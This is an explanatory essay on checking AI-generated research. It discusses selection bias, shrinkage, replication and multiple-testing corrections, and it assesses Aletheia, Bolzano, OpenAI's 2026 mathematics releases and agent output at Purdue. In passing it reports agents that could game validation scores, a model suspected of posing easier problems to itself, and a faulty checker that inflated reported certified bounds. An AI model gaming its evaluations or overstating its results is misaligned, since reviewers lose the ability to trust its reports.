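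The stress test may have been pointless there because the roadside computers were using only 4% of their capacity. When the researchers later tried the chosen rules on busier days, the strict verifier's picks did better than the weak one's.

The experiment has serious limits. The language model has only half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and its proposals were often no better than random ones. All the scheduling trials drew on the same 154 orders, so they were far from independent. In a check with deliberately varied rules, the three taxi verifiers rejected nearly the same share: 34.8%, 35.5% and 36.1%. The scheduling trials could have missed a real benefit of up to about 0.26 points. The result is good evidence that stricter checking does not always help, but we can learn little from it about verification for capable research agents.

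After seeing the results, the researchers noticed that the best random rule beat the language model's best in about half the trials. Pooling both sets of proposals would have raised the score of the chosen scheduling rule by 1.52 points, far more than using the strict verifier did. They conclude that varied proposals may matter more than strict checks. But the pooled set had 40 proposals instead of 20, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts. A fairer test would compare 20 proposals of each kind with 40 from the language model. Pooling also had no clear effect in the taxi domain, where the estimates were slightly negative. The researchers have registered a follow-up that varies the mix of proposals.

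### Testing the winner on fresh data

The simplest remedy for the optimizer's curse is to choose the winner with one set of data and measure it with another. In the example with equal variation in quality and error, the top-scored of 1,000 results has an average score of 4.58, but an independent second score averages 2.29, which matches its average true quality. Fresh data corrects the estimate without improving the choice. If a laboratory measures a hundred finalists on the same fresh data and reports the highest score, that score will again tend to be too high, because the laboratory has used the data to select a winner.

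*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building this separation into research agents. One signal would guide the search, and a protected validator would judge the final claims, returning only a verdict so that the agent has no score to try to raise. The paper cites an analysis of agents that chose their final solutions to MLE-bench competitions by validation score. Choosing by the hidden test score instead would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That probably overstates the loss from poor selection, since choosing by the hidden test score would also favour solutions that were lucky on that test.

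### Shrinking the scores

A laboratory without fresh data can shrink each score towards the average. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian version, which combines each estimate with what is known about the whole group. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) mentions an article with a similar solution, published a year after Smith and Winkler's. Both solutions use hierarchical models, which can estimate the spread of true quality from the batch. For example, if scores have a variance of 2 and repeated scoring of the same results shows an error variance of 1, the remaining variance of 1 must come from differences in quality, so the laboratory should halve each score's distance from the average.

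If all scores are equally reliable, shrinking them toward the mean leaves the ranking unchanged, though it still helps in deciding whether the top result is worth pursuing. When reliability differs, shrinking can change the ranking. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One result scores 4 with an error variance of 4, and another scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected qualities are 0.8 and 2.4, so the result with the lower score is probably better.

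This rule assumes that quality and errors are both normally distributed. If quality has a heavy tail, the rule shrinks the estimate for a truly exceptional result far too much.

### Replication

Repeating the measurement improves the choice. Averaging four independent scores for each of the 1,000 results cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the expected quality of the chosen result from 2.29 to 2.90, compared with 3.24 for a checker that made no mistakes. Rescoring only the leading results takes fewer measurements and keeps much of the benefit.

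Adding a second independent check with the same error rates to the accept-or-reject verifier would raise precision from 15% to 77%. But if half of the bad results that pass the first check would pass any similar check, the second check would raise precision only to 24%. A third would then lower it slightly, because it would reject a larger share of the remaining good results than of the bad ones.

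Language models used as judges share mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of MATH problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one gained almost nothing on MATH, since it raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 attempts per question, raised the share of questions where the system chose a right answer by 4.8 percentage points. Replication is therefore most useful when the second check works differently from the first, such as a proof checker after a language model, or a new experiment after a simulation.

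### Correcting for multiple tests

A test of statistical significance is also a verifier. It accepts a result if the *p-value*, the chance of getting a result at least as good if the idea has no effect, is below a chosen threshold. That threshold is the test's false positive rate, so with the usual 5%, a thousand useless ideas produce about 50 significant results.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a 5% threshold and a thousand tests, each result needs a p-value below 0.005%, which keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. This is sensible when a single false claim would be harmful, but it rejects many real effects.

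The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead limits the expected share of false results among those accepted. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit equal to its rank times the tolerated share, divided by the number of tests. It then accepts every result up to the last one whose p-value falls below its limit. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.2 and 0.6, and the tolerated share is 5%. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts the first three results. Bonferroni would accept only the first. The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of correlated ones.

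Either correction needs a complete count of the tests, including failures and versions that an agent tried and abandoned. *The era of (auto) research*, a talk by Bakouch (2026), describes agents that try to speed up model training, where a new record counts only if it passes a statistical threshold meant to rule out luck. If such a threshold were 5% and an agent submitted a hundred versions that were no better than the old record, at least one would pass 99.4% of the time. The threshold therefore must get stricter as submissions increase.

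These corrections deal only with luck. An exploit that raises the score on every run will pass any significance threshold and replicate on the same test, so finding it takes a different test or someone who reads the code.

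## What did large batches of automated results contain once they were checked?

Mathematicians have checked some or all of the accepted results from three batches of 700 to about 4,000 open problems each. Each batch produced far fewer useful results than it had problems, and faulty proofs accounted for only part of the difference.

### From 700 problems to four new answers

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities used Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model, to attempt all 700 problems then marked as open on Thomas Bloom's Erdős website. Aletheia's own verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, marked 212 answers as potentially correct.

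In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly cut the 212 results to 27 candidates, at the risk of some wrong judgements. Specialists then examined the 27 and consulted outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
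|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers the verifier marked as potentially correct | 212 | 30% |
| Answers the mathematicians could grade | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Also apparently new | 4 | 0.6% |

The mathematicians found 12 of the 212 answers too ambiguous to grade, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the 200 they graded, 137 were fundamentally flawed. The verifier's precision was 31.5% if every technically correct answer counts, 6.5% if the answer must also address the intended question, and 2% if it must also be new.

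The verifier's false positive rate was at least about 22%. It accepted 137 flawed answers, and the rate would be lowest if the other 488 attempts had all ended in flawed answers that it rejected, which gives 137 out of 625.

The human graders weren't perfectly reliable either. Five mathematicians read Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth objected to a step the model justified only by mentioning "standard comparison theorems". They argued about it and never agreed, so the paper uses an answer from a separate run.

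### Correct answers to the wrong question

Fifty of the 63 correct answers had no mathematical value. They solved a version of the problem that Erdős didn't intend, often a trivial one. Usually this happened because a technical term had several valid meanings. Bloom's site explains which meaning it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia those explanations. In other cases, the site or Erdős had left out a condition that made the problem hard.

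Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial solution to Problem 75 as the site stated it. The site had copied the statement accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős's own wording was flawed, which the researchers discovered only after consulting outside experts. A proof checker would not have caught any of these cases.

Of the other 13 answers, five were published solutions that Aletheia found, and four were solutions it worked out itself but that people later found in the literature. The remaining four appear to be new, though two of them solve only one part of a multi-part problem. The researchers read Aletheia's logs to make sure that it had not copied the four rediscovered solutions. It could still have absorbed them in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

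The researchers once counted nine new solutions instead of four. The number fell as they consulted more experts and again after they published the paper, each time because of something in the literature rather than a mathematical error. Searching for earlier solutions and working out what each problem meant took longer than any other step.

Some of the earlier solutions were very obscure. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in a passing remark, and its authors seem not to have known they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection contest for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues suspect that such duplicates are common because the solutions are so simple that they would have drawn no attention if a human had found them. They therefore treat their count of four as an upper limit.

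Their experts judged that none of the four new answers would be enough for a research paper, and that some were at the level of student exercises. The solution to problem 1051 is the most interesting, and human mathematicians later worked with AI to generalise it into a paper. Models have improved a lot since December 2025, so a current system would probably solve more of the 700. Many of its correct answers could still be ruled out because they answer a misread question or repeat a result from a forgotten paper.

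### Bolzano's four collections

A larger batch avoids some of these difficulties by taking its questions from research papers. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system of the same name, built mainly at Charles University in Prague. The team ran it on about 3,800 open problems that language models had extracted from four collections of papers. Later versions of the extraction process also used agents to search the literature, drop problems that had already been solved, and write out the rest with the necessary definitions.

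Bolzano works on a problem in rounds. In each round, several language models attempt proofs in parallel without seeing each other's answers. A verifier model then criticises their work and decides what to add to shared notes, which the next round starts from. If the verifier accepts a false lemma, the lemma can carry over into later rounds through the notes.

Domain experts had first used Bolzano on eight problems they chose, sometimes giving it strategic advice. They checked all eight proofs, and the researchers classified six results as publishable. In the large batch, Bolzano ran once on each problem, with no advice on individual problems. Language models then screened the outputs and flagged the promising ones for people to assess.

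| Collection | Problems | Model and rounds | Promising | Solved | Solved, as a share of promising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New preprints in combinatorics and algorithms | 1,600 | GPT-5.5, 4 rounds | 250 | 90 | 36% |
| Papers from the STOC 2026 conference | 420 | GPT-5.5, 4 rounds | 41 | 4 | 10% |
| Papers from earlier theory conferences | 900 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2 rounds | 57 | 40 | 70% |
| Midsummer Combinatorial Workshop | 880 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2 rounds | 137 | 80 | 58% |
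| Total | 3,800 | | 485 | 214 | 44% |

The row for STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, is the only one with confirmed solutions. The researchers chose four results from that collection, checked them carefully and sent them to the source papers' authors, who confirmed them. For two of the four, the authors reviewed only the main idea. The solved counts in the other rows are estimates that rely partly on language models, although the researchers say feedback from authors suggests the estimates are reasonable.

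The 10% for STOC is a minimum, since the collection may contain correct solutions that nobody has confirmed. In the other three collections, an estimated 210 of 444 promising outputs (47%) were solutions. If the same share held for STOC, it would have about 19 solutions instead of four. If we count only solutions that authors have confirmed, the whole batch has four.

GPT-5.6 Sol's promising outputs were more likely to be solutions than GPT-5.5's, even though GPT-5.6 Sol worked for fewer rounds. However, the two models worked on different problems, and the researchers changed their screening methods between experiments, so the difference may not be due to the model.

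One confirmed result concerns a type of optimisation problem. Bolzano constructed a polynomial of degree four in two variables, whose coefficients are all whole numbers or fractions, that is zero or negative at exactly one point. At least one coordinate of that point is irrational, so the problem's only solution cannot be written exactly using fractions. This result gives a definite answer to a question that researchers had asked in print, which few of Aletheia's results did.

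Bolzano failed in ways similar to Aletheia. Some of its proofs were invalid or needed an assumption that the problem did not include. Others solved a weaker version of the problem or rediscovered a known result.

### OpenAI's October release

The batch that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 is about as large as Bolzano's, but outsiders know much less about it. Its 722 manuscripts belong to 372 families of results. According to The Free Press Journal, a family can contain a main result and its consequences, supporting arguments or alternative proofs. The number of families is about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems. Using the number of manuscripts instead gives 18%, but this counts some discoveries several times.

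Neither figure is a success rate. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts are the results OpenAI considered significant enough to publish. The model may have solved other problems whose answers were too minor to include, and some of the published solutions may be wrong.

On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Infobae, OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims, clarify assumptions and update a citation.

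Reports differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found them in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which draws on Scientific American, says that experts detected the error behind the withdrawals. Infobae's article, published on 29 November, still gives the number of withdrawn manuscripts as three.

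The small number of withdrawals is weak evidence that the rest of the 722 manuscripts are sound, because nobody has published how many were carefully checked. If all of them were, the three withdrawals amount to an error rate of 0.4%, or 2.4% with the 14 revisions included. If experts had checked only 100 by the time of the revisions, the same 17 corrections would mean a rate of 17%.

Lean proofs provide better evidence. About 42% of the main results have one, according to Techno-Science. If each family has one main result, that is roughly 156 results with a formal proof and 216 without. Infobae reports that Sutherland, the MIT mathematician, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about those without Lean proofs.

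Even a Lean proof may not confirm the argument in the manuscript. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge examined OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. In such a case the theorem is probably true, but the written proof remains unchecked. The same could have happened with some of the October results.

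Mathematicians also disagree about how useful the manuscripts are. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era for mathematics. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand a paper on one of his favourite problems.

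They could all be right about the manuscripts they read. OpenAI's claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question in theoretical computer science. If that proof holds, it could be worth more than hundreds of the other results combined. Counting withdrawals gives every manuscript the same weight, so we learn little about whether the most valuable ones are correct.

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent of Aletheia's final table for this release. To produce one, experts would have to establish how many of the 372 main results are correct and new and also answer the question that mathematicians meant to ask.

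### Agents in machine-learning research

In machine learning, the batches with published outcomes are much smaller. *ResearchGym* (2026) tested whether an agent could improve on the baseline methods for research problems taken from published papers. The agent succeeded in only one of 15 runs, but one run also surpassed the published solution to its problem.

If the runs are independent, one success in 15 is compatible with a true success rate from 0.2% to 32%. At the observed rate of 6.7%, ten runs would have a 50% chance of producing at least one improvement. Someone who saw only one run could conclude that the agent can do research at the level of a published paper or that it cannot beat the baseline, depending on whether they saw the best run or a typical one.

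In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' own authors to judge the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but these authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers who grade answers to a question from their own paper know what the question was meant to find out, so they are less likely than other graders to accept a correct answer to the wrong question. But two attempts are far too few to estimate a success rate, because an agent that satisfied these graders 70% of the time would fail both attempts in 9% of cases.

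### Why the ratios are not comparable

First Proof is another small batch, and outsiders set its size in advance. Eleven mathematicians took ten problems from their own unpublished research and gave AI systems a week to solve them. OpenAI claimed six solutions and later withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. The next table compares First Proof with the other batches and with GPT-6 Astra's benchmark run on FrontierMath Erdős.

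| Batch | Attempted | Successes | Ratio | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | 700 problems | 13 | 1.9% | Mathematicians found it correct and on the intended question |
| Bolzano | 3,800 problems | 214 | 5.6% | Estimated solution, judged partly by language models |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 problems | 372 families | 9.3% | OpenAI thought it significant enough to publish |
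| First Proof | 10 problems | 5 | 50% | OpenAI thought it was probably correct |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 problems | 2 | 2.9% | Lean accepted a proof of the exact statement |
| ResearchGym | 15 runs | 1 | 6.7% | The agent beat the baseline |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 2 questions | 0 | 0% | The original authors accepted it |

Success rates depend heavily on how success is defined, so this table doesn't show that OpenAI's model is five times as good as Aletheia. Aletheia's rate is 9.0% if we count every technically correct answer and 0.6% if we count only the apparently new ones, a difference of a factor of 16. The 9.0% rate is close to OpenAI's 9.3%.

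The problems also differ in difficulty. Aletheia tried every problem on a list that included some very easy ones, whereas Bloom chose the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős because they looked hard and interesting. Many of Bolzano's questions came from recent preprints, so mathematicians may not have had much time to work on them. OpenAI has not published its full list of problems, so outsiders can't tell how hard they were.

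The amount of work per problem also differed. Bolzano used two or four rounds per problem, while each model in FrontierMath Erdős had a budget of up to $300. OpenAI's published results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro on average. This average excludes failed attempts, which may have taken more or less.

The results are counted in different units. Some of Bolzano's problems may appear in more than one of its collections, and one OpenAI family might answer several of the 4,000 problems. The systems also date from different months in a period of rapid progress.

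A fair comparison would run the systems on the same randomly chosen problems with the same budget and have the same experts grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. If two systems had true success rates of 5% and 10%, they would solve about 10 and 20 of 200 problems. That difference is barely large enough to distinguish from chance, so even a careful comparison needs hundreds of problems when success is this rare.

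### The missing denominator

The table leaves out one of the best-known batches because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many problems it contained. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results by an internal version of Astra in August 2026 and put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) takes this to be the cost of each solution and points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

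If every attempt cost $2,000, successful or not, OpenAI's ten solutions would have cost $4,000 each if it tried 20 problems and $200,000 each if it tried 1,000. The ten published proofs would be the same in both cases, but a mathematician with a favourite problem and $2,000 would have good reason to try the model once only in the first case.

The number of results that count as successes can also shrink after checking. OpenAI originally said that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that experts who read the proofs found that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

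OpenAI was more open in its October release, giving the number of problems it had posed, the average computing cost of its results, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. It had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study. The panel had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and not to turn breakthroughs into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

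OpenAI followed this advice only in part. Engadget reports that the company did not publish its prompts or the computing time for individual problems, and International Business Times adds that it did not name the model. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the prompts helped the model, or calculate the average computing time per solution, which has to include the time spent on unsolved problems.

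Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Mathematicians could then see which fields the model is weak in and whether the failures include easy questions. They could also test other systems on the same problems, which would turn a list of successes into a usable benchmark.

Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the 4,000 problems were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these problems itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point. If the mathematicians are right, the 4,000 problems are not a sample of what mathematicians want to know, and a model could raise its success rate by posing easier problems.

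On the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao, Feng and colleagues prominently reported how many answers were flawed or misdirected. They argue that claims about AI speeding up science tend to rest on successful cases alone. Such claims leave out the time people spend checking wrong answers, looking for subtle errors in nearly right ones, and searching the literature to find out whether a correct answer is new.

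The time people spend checking answers can cancel the benefit. Suppose that each of Aletheia's 13 useful answers saved a mathematician 40 hours, or 520 hours in total. That is 2.6 hours for each of the 200 graded answers. If checking took people longer than that per answer on average, the batch used more time than it saved, even though each of the 13 successes would look like a large gain.

Publishing the number of problems attempted in each batch does not fully remove the bias, because laboratories can also choose which batches to announce. Suppose that 20 teams each try 50 problems with a true success rate of 2%, and that a team announces its results only if it solves at least three. We would expect one or two teams to announce results. Their average reported success rate would be about 6.5%, more than three times the true rate, even if they reported all of their failures. Registering each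 batch publicly before running it would prevent this, since everyone could see which teams never published their results.

Outsiders sometimes can't examine the claimed successes either. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well founded. It did not release the 1,147-page proof, and Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before OpenAI releases it. Holding back a doubtful proof keeps other researchers from wasting time on it, but the announcement can't count as a success or a failure until the committee decides.

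### Auditing the rejected results

Even with a full list of attempts, readers can't tell how many good results the screening discarded. Bolzano's screen flagged 485 outputs as promising and left out 3,315. Nobody has systematically reviewed those 3,315, and Zámečník and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may be useful. So even if the estimate of 214 is exactly right, the total number of problems Bolzano solved is unknown.

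An audit can put an upper limit on the number of good outputs the screen missed. Suppose experts check a random 100 of the 3,315 unflagged outputs and find no good ones. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the unflagged outputs, or about 99, could still be good. The screen's sensitivity, the share of good outputs it caught, could therefore be anywhere from 68% to 100%.

| Outputs checked, none good | Upper limit on the share that are good | Good outputs that could be among the 3,315 |
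|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 199 |
| 100 | 3% | 99 |
| 300 | 1% | 33 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10 |

The rule of three slightly overstates these limits because it does not account for the audit removing outputs from the pile. An exact calculation lowers the limit of 99 to about 96 and the limit of 10 to 8.

A few good outputs would change the estimate considerably. If two of the 100 were good, the best estimate would be 66 missed solutions, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 233. At the upper end, the screen would have missed more solutions than it found.

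The same method applies to Aletheia, whose verifier left 488 of the 700 attempts unmarked. If experts checked 100 of those and found no good answers, the 488 could still contain up to about 15, compared with the 13 that the researchers found.

Checking near misses is the quicker way to find good results because they are the most likely to contain something good, but a laboratory can put an upper limit on the total number missed only if it also samples the outputs that look hopeless. Suppose that 315 of Bolzano's unflagged outputs were near misses and the other 3,000 looked hopeless. If experts checked 50 near misses and found five good ones, that would suggest about 32 in the whole group. If they also checked 50 of the hopeless outputs and found none, the upper limit for that group would still be 180.

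The graders should not know which outputs the screen rejected, because they might read those less carefully. The auditors can hide this by mixing in some accepted outputs, which would also show how often the graders agree with the screen's decisions to accept.

Accepted results need audits too. By the rough calculation above, about 216 of OpenAI's main results had no Lean proof. If experts chose 50 of these at random, checked every step and found no serious error, up to about 13 of the 216 could still be wrong. Such an audit would provide much stronger evidence than the present count of withdrawals, because we would know how many results the experts had checked.

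## What happens when results arrive faster than people can check them?

Paid experts can audit a single batch of results, but a field has a limited number of reviewers. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for science funders and policymakers.

### A model of limited review

Suppose a field produces N results in a month and its experts have time to review R of them properly. While N is below R, they can review everything, so they find more good results as output grows. Once N exceeds R, someone has to choose which results get a full review, using a quick screen such as a skim, the researchers' reputation or a score from a language model.

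The number of good results found then depends on how well the screen ranks them. This can be measured by how often the screen ranks a randomly chosen good result above a randomly chosen bad one, which is 50% for a screen that guesses. The table assumes that the experts can review 100 results and never misjudge one, and that the screen's scores for good and bad results follow two bell curves of equal width.

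| Results produced | Good ones among them | Found with a 50% screen | Found with a 76% screen | Found with a 92% screen | Found with a perfect screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 33 | 61 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 56 | 96 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 9 | 32 | 100 |

If one result in ten is good, extra output helps with any screen that does better than guessing, because it puts more good results near the top of the ranking. In the last row, the extra 9,000 results are all worthless, so there are only as many good results as there were with 1,000. The experts find 32 of them instead of 61 with the better screen, and 9 instead of 33 with the weaker one.

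Extra output can also do harm by making the screen less accurate. If output rises from 1,000 to 10,000 results and one in ten is still good, but the screen's accuracy drops from 92% to 76%, the experts find 56 good results instead of 61.

This could happen if the screen relies on signs of effort that AI makes easy to produce. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues linked language model use to an increase of 36% to 60% in preprints, depending on the archive. According to an essay in Persuasion, they also found that complex writing was no longer a sign of quality.

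Screening results also takes time. If experts have time to review 100 results, and screening a result takes 1% as long as reviewing it, screening 10,000 results uses up all of that time.

In the model, unreviewed results have no value, which is too pessimistic in some cases. A faster program is useful to anyone who runs it, even if no expert has read the code.

### Reported and exploited vulnerabilities

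Public records provide a rough test of whether more output has led to more important discoveries. In August 2026, METR compiled records from software security, mathematics and algorithm design, and looked for a change in the pace of discovery around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The sharpest change was in reported software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit.

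| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | AI-marked share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 1.3% |

The AI marks are an imperfect guide to whether finders used AI. For 14 of cURL's 15 marked reports, the mark refers to the finder's employer, an AI security company, and not to a method. Finders may also have used AI without mentioning it.

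The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited is growing much more slowly than the number reported. The security company VulnCheck, which METR quotes, counted 45% more reported vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more with known exploitation. The ratio of exploited to reported vulnerabilities therefore fell by about 24%.

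The extra reports could still be important. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure, and they may never use it if developers fix it first, which is the purpose of reporting it. Severity ratings don't require waiting to see whether attackers use a flaw. METR finds that reports of more severe flaws have generally grown less than the rest, though they have still accelerated.

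In cURL, by contrast, the share of vulnerabilities with a low severity rating fell from 78% in 2025 (seven of nine) to 61% in 2026 (22 of 36), and the number of more serious ones rose from two to 14. With only nine vulnerabilities in 2025, the change in share could easily be chance. The vulnerabilities from AI-marked reports in 2026 were less severe than the others. Twelve of those 15 had a low rating (80%), compared with 10 of the other 21 (48%), so AI-marked reports accounted for only three of the 14 more serious vulnerabilities.

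Spending may explain part of the growth in reports. Anthropic announced in April that it would donate up to $100 million of access to its Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and METR notes that other laboratories have similar programmes.

### Algorithms and mathematics

METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven records of progress in algorithms. The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points (a measure of playing strength) a year since 2013, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. Gurobi, a commercial program for optimisation problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025. AI systems have made five contributions to a contest to train a small language model quickly, but these account for a fairly small share of the progress.

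A shortage of reviewers is unlikely to explain this, since computers can score most of these results. METR suggests that people may have spent less on searching for such improvements, that language models may find them harder, or that AI laboratories may be keeping their discoveries secret. Agents may also have already found the improvements they are able to find, as in the apple-picking model.

In mathematics, the number of papers has grown much faster than any measure of their value. Monthly combinatorics submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. January was a typical month, as the 2025 average was 368. If referees' total time stays the same, each paper will get about half as much of it.

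It isn't clear how much of this growth comes from AI. According to *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026), cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, the share of mathematics preprints disclosing substantive use of AI rose from about 1% in March to 14% in August. Even 14% is too low to account for a doubling, unless AI use is much more common in combinatorics or many authors don't disclose it.

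METR also looked at five established lists of open problems and found that AI had helped to solve three of the problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain systems of polynomials can be inverted. It calls this weak evidence of acceleration. The longer list of Erdős problems shows a clearer rise in the rate of solutions, but METR had to guess many of the solution dates from the dates of papers cited on Bloom's website. The rate also rose in 2024, for reasons METR can't explain.

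### The Purdue experiment

Even a single research group can now produce more results than it can review. At Purdue University, Gusev and Bernal Neira ran their agents in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, ranging from a single topic to a whole field. In a sixth area, catalysis, they asked them to propose laboratory experiments. Most runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on one computer, through subscriptions costing $800 a month. At pay-per-use prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000.

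The agents produced material for 45 potential papers, including 22 complete drafts, and eight experimental programmes. Most of the claimed advances are small, such as a sharper version of a known bound. A few are larger, and one draft claims to resolve three published conjectures.

Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that if each of the 53 items takes three working days to check, one person would need about 160 working days. They think three days is more likely too few than too many. If the agents took four weeks to produce the items, eight full-time reviewers would be needed to keep up.

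Other scientists report a milder version of the same problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. Nearly half of the researchers also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*).

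People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. METR (2026) notes that participants in its early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) recounts that the study's 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, but the seven hours in the survey is still self-reported.

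Even accurate timing can overstate how much time AI saves if it stops when the draft is finished. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that some of the time the writer saves is instead spent by whoever later checks the work or finds the mistake. He proposes calculating a *breakeven defect cost*, the number of hours an undetected error must waste before the tool stops being worthwhile. For example, if AI saves ten hours per paper but adds 0.05 undetected errors per paper, the breakeven cost is 10/0.05, or 200 hours per error. An error that misled a whole field could easily waste more time than that.

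### Sound work that nobody reads

Gusev and Bernal Neira believe that most of their agents' output is solid research of ordinary importance. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Some results have Lean proofs, but the researchers had not yet confirmed that the formal statements match the drafts. As with the corrections to OpenAI's manuscripts, the number of errors found means little unless we know how many results people checked.

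The agents also caught some of their own mistakes. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. Another agent then found that their checking program had accepted invalid steps, and after repairs the number in the final draft fell to 203. Agents can therefore do useful reviewing, but a result can look finished even when the program that checked it is faulty.

A more pessimistic view is that so much unreviewed work will make the few results that matter hard to find. Both views could be right. Suppose that all 45 potential papers are correct, but only three are important. A reviewer who spends 30 working days on ten of them, chosen at random, has a 46% chance of missing all three. To choose better, the reviewer would need a way to rank the papers by importance, and knowing that they are all correct doesn't provide one.

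Evidence from software development suggests that producing work faster doesn't always speed up the whole process. Liang cites Google's DORA survey of about 39,000 professionals, in which 75% said they felt more productive with AI. But each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less software delivered and 7.2% less stability. The figures date from 2024 and show only a correlation, so they are weak evidence about current research agents.

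### How far proof checkers help

A proof checker lets a field review more results, because experts no longer have to follow every step of a proof. They still need to read the formal statement and its definitions, but these are usually far shorter. If checking a result took half a day instead of three days, one person could review six times as many for correctness, though not for novelty or importance.

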